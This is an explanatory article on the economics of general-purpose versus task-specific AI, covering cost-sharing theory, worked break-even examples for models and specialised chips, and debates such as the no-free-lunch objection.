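# Economic drivers of general-purpose versus task-specific AI development

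## What makes a machine or an AI model general-purpose

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, including some its developers did not specifically train it to do. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Each can translate, write programs, summarise contracts and answer questions about tax. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition. Developers design and train a task-specific system for a single task or a narrow family of tasks, such as filtering spam, playing chess or estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. An adapted model, which lies between the two, is a general-purpose model that someone has trained further for one field or task.

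Companies and researchers now put most of their money and effort into general-purpose models, but task-specific systems are still widely used. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan look back at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will fare or behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses rely on decades-old types of simple statistical model with a few hand-picked variables. One reason is safety, since complex models are harder to check before use.

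Economists also use the term "general-purpose technology" for one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further invention in the industries that use it. Electricity is the usual example. The term describes a whole technology, so it can apply even if each machine that uses the technology does only one job, as a washing machine does.

Generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts it with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess and also did well at Atari video games. The method was general, but each trained network was still task-specific, since playing chess required training a different network from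 the one that played Go.

In a related complaint, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that calling protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots all "AI" creates the illusion of a single flexible technology when they are separate systems. This is right about protein folding and chess engines, but it is no longer right about translation and chat, because one language model does both.

### Four levels of generality

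It helps to specify whether "general-purpose" describes the chip, the program or model that runs on it, the product a customer pays for, or the company that sells the product.

A universal processor, such as the central processing unit of a laptop, can run any program. A specialised processor does a narrow range of calculations faster or with less power. Many chips fall between the two. *The General Purpose Pendulum* (Loukides, 2022) points out that graphics processors, which developers use to train many AI models, are specialised, but much less so than the dedicated vector processors that came before them.

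The levels can differ in generality within one product. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, uses a Claude model that can draft a letter as readily as a program. The model works within a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let it act on its own, here by reading files and running commands. The general model runs on a specialised chip, and Anthropic sells it as a coding tool. Anthropic also sells a general chat assistant.

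The opposite combination, flexible electronics inside a single-purpose product, is older. Loukides notes that the word processors of the 1970s were essentially early personal computers designed for typing. Personal computers soon replaced them.

The difference between a model and a product matters when estimating costs. Narayanan's World Bank talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, classify language models as methods and AI code editors as products, with a "big gap" between the two. A general product may also contain several models. When OpenAI brought GPT-5 to ChatGPT in 2025, an automatic switcher chose which model handled each question. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that before then, fewer than 1% of users used the slower "thinking" models on any given day. They took the release as a sign that developers were shifting their emphasis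 from models to products.

### The ladder of generality

Kapoor and Narayanan describe progress in computing methods as a "ladder of generality", in which each rung builds on the ones below. Each step up reduces the effort a programmer needs to get the computer to do a new task and expands the set of tasks that a given amount of effort can cover.

The least general machines have their task built into the hardware. Herman Hollerith's electrical tabulating machine of the 1890s counted punched cards, and Britain's wartime Bombe broke codes. A different task required rebuilding the machine or making another one.

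The stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it needs only a new program, not new hardware, to perform a new task. Semiconductor Engineering's *Von Neumann Is Struggling* describes a single machine able to perform any programmed task as a breakthrough in the early days of computing. Somebody still has to work out the logic of each task and write it down step by step, which is manageable for a payroll but nearly impossible for recognising a face.

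With machine learning, programmers no longer have to write the logic themselves. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account, they only have to collect training examples, though early versions required more work than that. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) gives the example of fraud detection, where a team had to study how fraud works and then construct by hand the variables that the algorithm would weigh. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, automated much of that work, and the landmark was an image-recognition network in 2012. Developers still had to collect and label new examples for every task.

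Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, using very large and varied data. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, before anyone has settled on a task. Adapting the model to a new task then takes a much smaller set of examples and a short round of further training.

The most general-purpose models are those that follow instructions. Developers make them through post-training, the later stages of training that shape a pretrained model's skills and behaviour. These include fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. To give the resulting model a new task, a user only has to describe it in ordinary language, perhaps with a few worked examples.

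The prompt that describes a task to a general-purpose model can be long. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three co-authors, pointed out that by Google's own account the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that the agents worked inside a scaffold with specialised roles. Explanations in a prompt also don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the next user with the same task has to explain it again.

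Kapoor and Narayanan claim that the ladder helps only with some tasks. Language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round on real roads could be than the last.

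They also object to a common reading of the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They think this holds for methods but has never been close to true of products. A social media recommender runs on fairly general machine learning, yet the hand-written code around it can run to about a million lines. They wrote this in April 2025. Coding agents have since begun to write such code, and the Google experiment, though its write-up has gaps, suggests that building products is taking less effort too.

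### One inbox, three ways to sort it

Suppose a mail-order company receives 10,000 customer emails a day and wants to sort them into eight folders, such as refunds, late deliveries and complaints.

A company could train a task-specific classifier to sort its emails into folders. Staff first label several thousand old emails by folder. A simple program counts the words in each email, and training adjusts a weight for every pairing of word and folder until the correct folder usually gets the highest total. For example, the word "parcel" might add to the total for deliveries and "broken" to the total for complaints. The trained classifier runs on any office computer.

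The company could instead fine-tune a pretrained model on a few hundred labelled emails. It needs fewer examples because of transfer, the effect of training on one task on performance at another. "Where is my order?" and "the package never turned up" share no words, but pretraining on ordinary text has already linked them. Transfer can also do harm, as heavy fine-tuning on the eight folders may make the model worse at other tasks. Adaptation also lets developers use different data at each stage. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan observed that Google's published policies would fit pretraining on public data alone, then fine-tuning on private data for uses such as a bot that answers email.

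In the third option, the company doesn't train a model. It writes a paragraph that names the folders and sends it, with each email, to a general-purpose model over the internet.

| | Task-specific classifier | Adapted model | Prompted general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the first email | Label thousands of emails, train from scratch | Label hundreds, fine-tune | Write and test a prompt |
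| Adding a ninth folder | New labels and retraining | New labels and more fine-tuning | One more sentence |
| Computation per email | Very little | Depends on the model's size | Usually the most |
| Drafting a reply too | Not possible | Possible if fine-tuning left the skill intact | Another sentence or two |

Labelling those emails is a fixed cost, meaning money spent once, before any use. Designing a chip or pretraining a large model is a much larger fixed cost. The running cost is the cost of each use, which for an AI model is mainly the computation needed to produce an answer. Chip design is the extreme case of a high fixed cost followed by a low cost per unit. Loukides repeats the industry's quip that the first unit costs ten billion dollars and every later one costs a penny. Copying an AI model costs even less, but running it requires computation for every answer.

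Developers charge for that computation by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If an email and its instructions come to 500 tokens, the company sends 5 million tokens a day. In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan compared OpenAI's price of $20 per million tokens for an older model with its price of 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which was more capable. Not counting the few tokens in each answer, the company's daily bill drops from $100 to 75 cents. If the classifier cost $10,000 to build and almost nothing to run, and sorted equally well, it would pay for itself in 100 days at the old price and in about 36 years at the new one. Higher volume favors the classifier. An email provider that screens ten billion messages a day would owe $750,000 a day even at the lower price, and would surely build the classifier.

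The company can also combine the two through distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The general-purpose model could sort 50,000 old emails for $3.75 at the lower price, and the company could train its classifier on the results. The large model's generality would make the narrow system cheaper, because staff would not have to label anything.

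### Who gains and who pays

Hasan and colleagues argue that anyone who designs a model has to trade off generality, accuracy and simplicity. In their account, chatbots seem to escape this trade-off, being broad, fairly accurate and easy to use, because the complexity has moved from the user to the organisation. At the bank Morgan Stanley, an adviser gets a meeting summary, a draft email and updated client records about forty seconds after a client meeting. This work used to take half an hour. It now depends on data pipelines that must satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and an oversight group.

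They put the trade-off into a formula:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

A is accuracy, G is generality and S is simplicity, where a low S means a lot of hidden complexity; α and β are positive numbers that set the shape of the curve. In an invented example with α = 2 and β = 1, a system with S = 0.5 and G = 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.5. Narrowing it to G = 0.1 raises accuracy to 0.7, while keeping G at 0.5 and lowering S to 0.2 raises it to about 0.74. A buyer who wants more accuracy can therefore give up breadth or have somebody pay for more complexity. Hasan and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and don't measure the curve, so evidence is still needed to show which route is cheaper.

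Different people also pay the costs. In the email example, the model's developer has paid for pretraining and must recover the money from many customers with unrelated tasks. The mail-order company avoids most of the fixed cost, but it pays a running cost and still has to catch the misfiled complaints. Sellers of general models also pay for specialised work. Narayanan and Kapoor report that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly to farmers, to fit its models to jobs like recommending pesticide use.

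An economic case for generality therefore has to establish who gains from it, who pays for it, and at which of the four levels, since the answers can differ between levels. Loukides observes that custom chips have been available only to well-financed companies that sell chips or can buy them in very large quantities, such as Amazon and Google. Demand can reach such quantities when customers use the same few general models for thousands of unrelated tasks, so general models can make specialised chips affordable.

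## Economic theory: sharing one large fixed cost across many uses

When thousands of unrelated tasks run on one model, each has to cover only a small share of its training cost. Economists worked out much of this reasoning before large language models existed, using steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors as examples.

### How a technology and its users improve each other

The standard theory comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992; journal version 1995). It rests on a link between research on a shared technology and research in the industries that use it. When the technology improves, those industries get more out of their own inventions, and those inventions raise demand for further improvements.

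Electric motors are one example. A steam-powered factory had to place its machines where belts and shafts could reach them. Small electric motors let managers arrange machines to suit the flow of work, and this redesign probably raised productivity more than cheaper power did. In the United States, electric motors grew from under 5% of manufacturers' installed horsepower around 1900 to over 80% by 1930.

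Their electronics example bears more directly on the choice between general and specialised designs. A digital watch counts with circuits instead of gears, though the circuits often need far more steps to do the same job. Gears come in many sizes, so no single gear sells in very large numbers, whereas the counting circuit in a watch is identical to one in a computer. The savings from mass-producing one standard part outweigh the inefficiency of adapting it to each job, so a general part can be cheaper even if it is a less efficient design for every product that uses it.

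In the formal model, a supplier chooses the quality z and the price w of the shared technology. Each using industry a then chooses how far to advance its own technology, T_a, so as to maximise

π_a(w, z, T_a) − C_a(T_a)

where π_a is what the industry earns and C_a is what its research costs. The key assumption is that raising T_a pays better when z is higher. A faster chip makes it worthwhile for computer makers to design better computers, which sell more chips, which makes it worthwhile to design a faster chip. Rising quality also draws in industries that had no use for the technology before.

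Both sides nonetheless invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own research but receives only part of the value. In an invented example, a supplier and a user spend z and T million dollars on research and together create 4(zT)^(1/4) million dollars of value. Their joint gain is largest when each spends $1 million, which creates $4 million of value and leaves $2 million after research costs. If each receives half the value, each will spend only $250,000, reducing the value to $2 million and the joint gain to $1.5 million. Part of the shortfall arises because each side's cuts make the other's research less valuable. If the user had kept spending $1 million, the supplier would have spent about $400,000.

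No simple price solves this. Charging only what each unit costs to make gives users the right incentive to invent but leaves the supplier no money for research, while a price that captures all the value leaves users no reason to invent. A second problem arises among the industries that use the technology. Each new industry that buys it helps pay for quality that all the others enjoy, but ignores that benefit when deciding what to spend. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that big, demanding buyers can start the loop, as the US Defense Department, the Bell telephone system and IBM did for microelectronics.

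Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, emphasize the costs that users bear when they adopt a general-purpose technology. They review a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records, which found that hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs six years later, with little benefit. The paper treats AI as a general-purpose technology for the sake of argument, but leaves open whether it is a new one, an extension of computing, or not one at all.

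The theory explains why money flows to a technology that many industries share, but it doesn't show that this technology should be a single trained model. The feedback would still work if the shared input were a chip, or a training method that produces a separate network for each job. The theory also predicts that markets spend too little on the shared technology, so the view that companies spend too much on general models needs a different argument, such as wasteful duplication between rivals.

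### Why one trained model can serve many industries

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that others can adapt. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides its cost into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a much smaller fixed cost for fine-tuning in each area of application, and a low running cost for each answer. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computation that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, at a time when OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o output.

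High fixed costs and low running costs produce economies of scale, meaning that the average cost of an answer falls as the number of answers rises. A chess program has these too. What sets general models apart is economies of scope, the savings from producing several things together instead of separately. In symbols, they exist when

C(A and B) < C(A) + C(B)

where C is the total cost of providing the tasks in the brackets. One model can correct prose, plan holidays and find errors in programs, so three businesses can share one pretraining bill. In an earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Korinek and Vipra give this as the reason why technology companies are willing to spend so much on pretraining. They expect the economies of scope to be very large, but they infer this from the range of uses and do not measure it.

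Korinek and Vipra see large fixed costs pushing the market toward a single company. Spending on computation for the leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and the more a model costs, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support. Growth in the market works against this, and so far new developers have kept entering. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The industry therefore pays for pretraining many times over, and each developer can spread its own pretraining cost only across its own customers.

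### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a general model costs $100 million to train and $2 per 1,000 calls to run, where a call is one request and its answer. A task-specific model costs $3 million to build and $0.20 per 1,000 calls to run. For now, the example assumes that both do every task equally well.

Leaving running costs aside, 33 task-specific models cost $99 million and 34 cost $102 million, so the general model is cheaper to build above about 33 tasks.

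Once it exists, the $100 million is gone whatever anyone decides next, and only the extra costs matter. A separate model for one task costs another $3 million and saves $1.80 on every 1,000 calls, so it pays for itself after

$3,000,000 ÷ $1.80 × 1,000 ≈ 1.67 billion calls

Over a working life of two years, that is about 2.3 million calls a day. At 10,000 emails a day, the mail-order company would need more than 450 years to reach the two-year total, while an email provider that screens ten billion messages a day would reach it in four hours.

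Now suppose there are 1,000 tasks. Of these, 990 are small, with 10 million calls each, and ten are huge, with 10 billion calls each.

| Plan | Building | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model for everything | $100.0m | $219.8m | $319.8m |
| A separate model for every task | $3,000.0m | $22.0m | $3,022.0m |
| General model for the 990 small tasks, separate models for the ten huge ones | $130.0m | $39.8m | $169.8m |

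In the cheapest plan, the general model handles 99% of the tasks, while task-specific models handle 91% of the calls. Which kind of AI appears dominant therefore depends on whether one counts tasks or calls.

Many of the small tasks would not get done without the general model. If a task is worth $50,000, building a $3 million model for it makes no sense, but 10 million calls to an existing general model cost $20,000. This is the growing set of users in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory.

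The break-even points depend on call volume and accuracy. At 1 billion calls per task, the general model saves $3 million per task in building costs but costs $1.8 million more to run, so it takes 84 tasks to justify training it. If the task-specific model makes one fewer error per 1,000 calls, and each error costs $10, the call volume that justifies building it drops from 1.67 billion to about 254 million. If the general model is more accurate, that volume rises, and possibly no volume would justify a separate model.

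The price customers pay may differ from the running cost. If the seller charges $5 per 1,000 calls, a separate model pays off after 625 million calls. Competition that pushes prices towards running costs keeps more tasks on the general model, but leaves the developer with less to recover the $100 million. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. Thompson and Spanuth calculated a similar break-even point for specialised processors, which also depends on the steady improvement of general-purpose processors.

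### What cheap adaptation changes

So far every narrow model has started from nothing. Adaptation offers a cheaper way to get one.

Some fine-tuning makes a general model good enough for a task without making it cheaper to run. If this fine-tuning costs $100,000 per task, the general model becomes cheaper to build at 35 tasks instead of 34, a negligible difference. If it costs $2 million per task, the general model saves only $1 million per task and must serve more than 100 tasks to be cheaper. The case for generality therefore depends on how much less it costs to adapt a model than to build one from scratch.

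Distillation can lower the running cost as well. Suppose that distilling a general model costs $50,000 and yields a small model that does one task equally well for $0.20 per 1,000 calls. Splitting off a task then pays for itself after about 28 million calls, and nobody has a reason to spend $3 million training a model from scratch. Narrow models would multiply, but their low price would depend on the general models they were distilled from. Most models in use could then be specialised even while most of the training money still went into general ones.

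### Does generality pay?

Forecasters were already debating general versus narrow systems when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was new. The case for narrow systems was that it is often easier to make two programs that each do one task well than one program that does both. At the time, for example, it was easier to train a separate program for each Atari game than one for all of them. Biology and economics seemed to offer parallels, since larger organisms have more specialised cells and larger economies have more specialised workers.

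The worked example leaves out several advantages of a general model. A user doesn't have to find a specialised service for each new task and learn how to connect to it. A business that doesn't know which tasks it will face next year avoids the delay of building or buying a tool for each. Separate systems also need coordinating when they work on the same job.

The amount of task-specific data may matter more than any of these factors. Shakespeare left only 154 sonnets, so a developer who wants a model to write them has to train it on general English first and specialise it afterwards. With a trillion sonnets, training on sonnets alone might work best. Scarce data is therefore a reason to train a model broadly, even if it will be used for only one task.

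One reply was that AI might eventually become very good at producing and coordinating narrow systems on demand. In the example, if automated programming cut the price of a task-specific model from $3 million to $30,000, the general model would be cheaper to build only if it covered at least 3,334 tasks, and a task could justify its own model after 17 million calls. This seems more plausible now that coding agents can do much of the work. But those agents run on general models, so building cheap narrow systems might still require a general model.

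### Train once, deploy many

A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for, while each human worker must learn the job separately. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, expressed this as a formula for how output grows with computation.

Let T be the computation used to train a model, I the computation used to run it, and f(T, I) the output, such as lines of code of a given quality. The analysis depends on two assumptions.

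1. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. So f(T, I) = g(T) · I, where g(T) is the output per unit of running computation.
2. Developers can trade training against running. If they divide training computation by any factor x, they can keep output unchanged by multiplying running computation by x^c, for some positive number c. So f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c).

The second assumption reflects actual techniques. Distillation and longer training raise the upfront cost and lower the cost of each answer. Letting a model reason at length, or sampling many answers and keeping the best, does the reverse.

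Since the second equation holds for every x, it holds for x = T:

f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c)

By the first assumption, the right-hand side equals g(1) · I · T^c. Since g(1) is constant, output is proportional to I · T^c.

If c = 1, which is close to Epoch AI's rough but very uncertain estimate, doubling either the running computation or the training computation alone doubles output. A company that doubles its stock of chips can double both and get four times the output. If c = 0.5, it would get about 2.8 times the output.

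Such growth cannot continue forever. Developers can usually trade computation in training for computation in running the model only over a few orders of magnitude, though Epoch AI shows that returns still increase if developers keep the two within a fixed ratio of each other. Every product also needs some minimum amount of computation, so gains on a task must stop beyond some level of training. Finally, the formula measures output rather than revenue, and four times as many translations will not bring in four times the money if the price of a translation falls.

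The formula also explains why models are large better than it explains why they are general. A chess program, too, needs training only once, and that cost can be spread over every move it plays. Explaining generality requires a further assumption about how much training on one task helps with others.

Suppose that ten tasks each have the same budget of computation, k, with c = 1. Half of each budget goes to training and half to running, which is the best split in this case. Ten separate models produce 10 × (k/2) × (k/2) = 2.5k² in total. Now pool the budgets in one model, and let s be the share of the training on one task that helps with any other. Each task then benefits from its own training plus a fraction s of the training on the other nine, and total output changes by a factor of

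1 + 9s

If training on every task helped fully with every other, s would be 1 and the pooled model would produce ten times as much. With s = 0.1 it would produce 1.9 times as much, and with s = 0 pooling would gain nothing. If the tasks interfered with each other and s were −0.05, output would fall by 45%. This extension goes beyond Epoch AI's formula, and it leaves out the extra running cost of a model that carries knowledge a given task doesn't need. But it shows that the case for general models depends on s, which only experiments can measure.

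### The no-free-lunch objection

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that specialized AI will keep beating general-purpose AI. They cite Wolpert and Macready's (1997) "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning or search method works best for every problem.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. Across all eight possible strings, each opening pair is followed by a zero as often as by a one, so every guessing rule is right half the time. A rule can do better only if some strings are more common than others.

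They also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few should beat it. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins with training and a design aimed at that one problem, and they argue that the AI that does this work should not also be the one that folds laundry. They also cite "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for capacity in a network and make each other worse, the case where s is below zero.

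The theorem is correct, but it supports specialisation less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. It applies when every conceivable problem is equally likely, and then a specialist has no advantage either. AlphaFold works because real proteins follow regularities. A general model can likewise exploit regularities shared by many tasks, if they exist. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that gains require assumptions about the problems, and that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

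Office tasks very probably share enough knowledge to justify training one model for all of them. Summarising a contract, answering a complaint and translating a manual all draw on the same grammar and many of the same facts. Translation into languages with few written examples improves when the model also trains on other languages. A pretrained model can also be adapted to a new task with few examples, which would be impossible if tasks had nothing in common. The case is weaker for tasks as different as predicting protein structures and doing laundry. Both involve some physics, but training a robot to handle shirts seems unlikely to improve predictions about proteins.

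The resource argument has a different weakness: it assumes that the budget stays fixed as the list of tasks grows. In a market, more tasks bring more paying customers. A developer with a thousand kinds of customer can afford a training run that no single kind would pay for, so each task may get more useful training from a shared model than from a model of its own. The resource argument still holds when a task has a large budget of its own and gains little from the others, as may be the case for protein prediction.

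Goldfeder and colleagues report an exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Both men say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both points can be true, but the economics doesn't depend on either, because customers pay for programs, summaries and translations, not for the ability to compute arbitrary functions.

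They also regard models that send each input through only some of their parameters as a concession to specialisation. This design specialises parts of the network, but the developer still trains the parts together and sells them as one model, so it keeps the shared training and lowers the running cost. In the worked example, it would bring the general model's running cost of $2 closer to the specialised model's $0.20 and keep more of the large tasks on the general model.

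### Is "good enough" the better target?

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, make a more practical objection: most uses don't need generality, so buyers shouldn't pay for it. They propose "task-relevant sufficiency", which means reaching expert level in one field within a tight budget of energy and money. In their formula, the best model is the one with the highest value of

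P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

where P is the performance of model M in the field, E the energy it uses over its whole life, C its economic cost, and λ a weight that reflects the constraints on deployment.

They are right to emphasize running costs. They cite an estimate that running models takes 80–90% of all AI computing power. In the worked example, the cost of running the general model exceeds the $100 million cost of training it after 50 billion calls. A low cost per answer matters more as a model is used more, which strengthens the case for narrow models on the most heavily used tasks.

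The size of the saving is harder to establish. Belova and colleagues estimate that a small model on a laptop uses about 3 joules (around 0.001 watt-hours) to answer a short prompt, while the large DeepSeek-R1 model uses about 29 watt-hours to answer a long query. These workloads are too different to compare, as they warn. The same DeepSeek-R1 query takes about 7 watt-hours on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so how a company runs a model can change its energy use fourfold.

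The formula is flawed because it scores a model in one field and does not say how to divide costs that many fields share. Its answer can therefore reverse depending on who else uses the model. For one of the small tasks in the worked example, a task-specific model costs about $3 million, counting only money. Charging the general model's full $100 million to that task makes the general model look 33 times as expensive. Dividing the $100 million among all 1,000 tasks brings the task's share to $120,000, including its calls, which is 1/25 of the cost of the task-specific model.

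A ratio also has no minimum standard. A medical model with half the performance at a tenth of the cost would score five times higher, even if its diagnoses were too poor to use. A rule closer to the word "sufficiency" would set the required performance first and then pick the cheapest model that reaches it. Under that rule, a narrow model would often be the better choice for high-volume, stable tasks with a clear standard, while a general model would be better for low-volume or changing tasks.

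Belova and colleagues' proposal also relies on some generality. They envisage a "society" of small specialist models, with a coordinating model that splits up each request, sends the parts to the right specialists and combines their answers. The coordinator has to interpret whatever a user might ask, and they describe it as a lightweight, general-purpose language model.

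## When specialised hardware pays: a break-even model from the chip industry

The worked example assumed that neither the general model nor the task-specific one changes. In practice the general model keeps improving, so anyone paying for a specialised one has to ask how long the specialised model's advantage will last. Chip buyers have faced this question for decades, and Thompson and Spanuth (2021) answer it with a break-even model in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*.

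Household electric motors are an earlier example of competition between general-purpose and specialised designs. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own electric motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several of the hand-powered appliances a family already owned. Specialised motors still prevailed, and a modern blender has a motor 350 times as powerful as the one in a hand-held fan. In a 2018 working paper, Thompson and Spanuth attribute this to slow progress. If motors had improved as quickly as computer chips did, one design might have become powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan.

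### The buyer's comparison

A buyer can spend a sum of money on one specialised processor, or spend the same sum over several years on a series of universal processors, each better than the last. The specialised processor is faster at first, but its performance, P_s, stays constant. The performance of the universal processors starts at P_u and grows continuously at rate r. (An improvement of 48% a year corresponds to r = ln 1.48, or about 0.39.) T is the number of years over which the two options cost the same. The specialised processor is the better buy if it does at least as much work over that period:

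P_s × T ≥ P_u × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

The left side is a constant speed multiplied by time, and the right side adds up a speed that keeps growing. Dividing both sides by P_u × T gives the speed-up that a specialised chip has to offer:

P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

T depends on how many specialised chips, N, share the cost of the design. Thompson and Spanuth put that fixed cost at $30 million, using an older manufacturing process. They assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to make, that a universal chip carries another $50 of its maker's fixed costs, and that its owner keeps it for four years. A universal chip therefore costs $100 and a specialised one costs $50 plus its share of the $30 million. If both sellers add the same percentage markup, it cancels out, leaving

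T = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000/N) / 100

With a million chips, for instance, each specialised chip costs $80 and T is 3.2 years. Thompson and Spanuth solved the two equations using the improvement rates from official US price statistics for 2000–2004 (48% a year) and 2008–2013 (8% a year). The years in the table come from the same equations.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Years until total work is equal | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years until total work is equal |
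|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 81,000 | 16 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 47 |
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16.5 | 15,000 | 84 |

If a specialised chip starts out twice as fast as universal chips, and universal chips improve by 48% a year, they match its speed after 1.8 years and the total work it has done since the start after 3.2 years. If they improve by 8% a year, they need 9 years to match its speed and about 16 to match its total work. A chip that stays ahead for longer can justify a higher price, so its designer can recover the $30 million from fewer buyers.

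The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact volumes. At a million units, the specialised chip is cheaper than a universal one and twice as fast, yet in the model it only breaks even. This is because the universal chip's performance rises every day in the model, although its owner buys a new one only every four years. If performance rises only at each purchase, the break-even volume for a 2-fold speed-up falls to about 350,000 chips when progress is 48% a year and 68,000 when it is 8%, so slower progress still cuts the required volume by a factor of five.

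The bottom row has a different problem, since nobody will run a chip for 84 years. At 15,000 units, each specialised chip costs about $2,000. That sum would buy 20 universal chips, but even if the work can be split among them, they are only 20 times as fast as one. The 100-fold chip would therefore be the better buy in that comparison too, for reasons that have little to do with the rate of progress.

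The cost of rewriting software raises the break-even point for specialised hardware. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program for a new kind of chip costs $11 per line, which adds about $1 million for 100,000 lines and roughly $500 million for a program the size of Microsoft Office. The expense also discourages users from switching back.

### Which work suits a specialised chip

Specialised hardware offers large speed-ups only for some calculations. A universal processor has to run programs that jump unpredictably from one step to another, so its designers devote a lot of space to cache, fast memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A designer who knows the calculation in advance can use that space for more arithmetic circuits.

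Thompson and Spanuth list four traits of work that gains from specialised hardware: many calculations can run in parallel, the steps are stable and arrive at regular intervals, each calculation needs little new data from memory, and approximate numbers are good enough. Training a neural network has all four. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Thousands of these multiplications can happen at once, their order is known beforehand, each number fetched from memory is used in many of them, and small rounding errors rarely matter.

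The Nvidia graphics processor in the comparison does 3,584 calculations in parallel, against 28 for an Intel central processor, but runs at about a third of the clock speed. It moves almost ten times as much data per second but takes longer to fetch each piece. In Nvidia's own tests, graphics processors sped up a plasma physics program 5-fold and the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest more than 35-fold.

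The market for a suitable task must also be large enough to cover the cost of a specialised chip. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* contrasts databases, which are used everywhere but gain little from specialised chips, with climate modelling, which would gain but has too small a market.

### The fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth argue that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop between better chips and more users can also run backwards, and they call this the "fragmenting cycle".

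Until about 2004, smaller transistors also made chips faster. When a physical limit ended this, universal processors improved more slowly and their owners had less reason to replace them. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were keeping computers for five to six years instead of four. Some users also switched to specialised chips. The remaining sales then had to fund increasingly expensive factories. A leading-edge plant cost about $7 billion in 2017. Over the previous 25 years, that cost had risen 11% a year, while the chip market grew about 5% a year. The number of companies with such plants fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2016. As less money is available for improvement, universal processors progress more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch to specialised chips.

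Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with powerful specialised chips and a "slow lane" of applications that rely on general-purpose processors, which would improve more and more slowly. They extended the cost trends and calculated that by sometime between 2026 and 2032 the industry could support only one leading-edge manufacturer. They meant this as proof that the trends had to break, which would itself slow progress.

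### What happened to AI chips

The prediction about the fast lane has held up well. Google, an early case, estimated in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It instead designed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), at a fixed cost that experts put at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a gain equal to seven years of Moore's law, or about 11-fold if performance doubles every two years. By October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, reported demand for TPUs from nearly 100 customers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026).

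Amazon's custom chips were bringing in revenue at a rate of $25 billion a year at the same date. Amazon (2026) put the figure for its whole cloud business at $184 billion. The $25 billion overstates the case for specialisation because it includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, as well as Trainium, a specialised AI chip. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports Amazon's statement that the two lines together saved customers more than $2 billion in one quarter, and its plan to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027.

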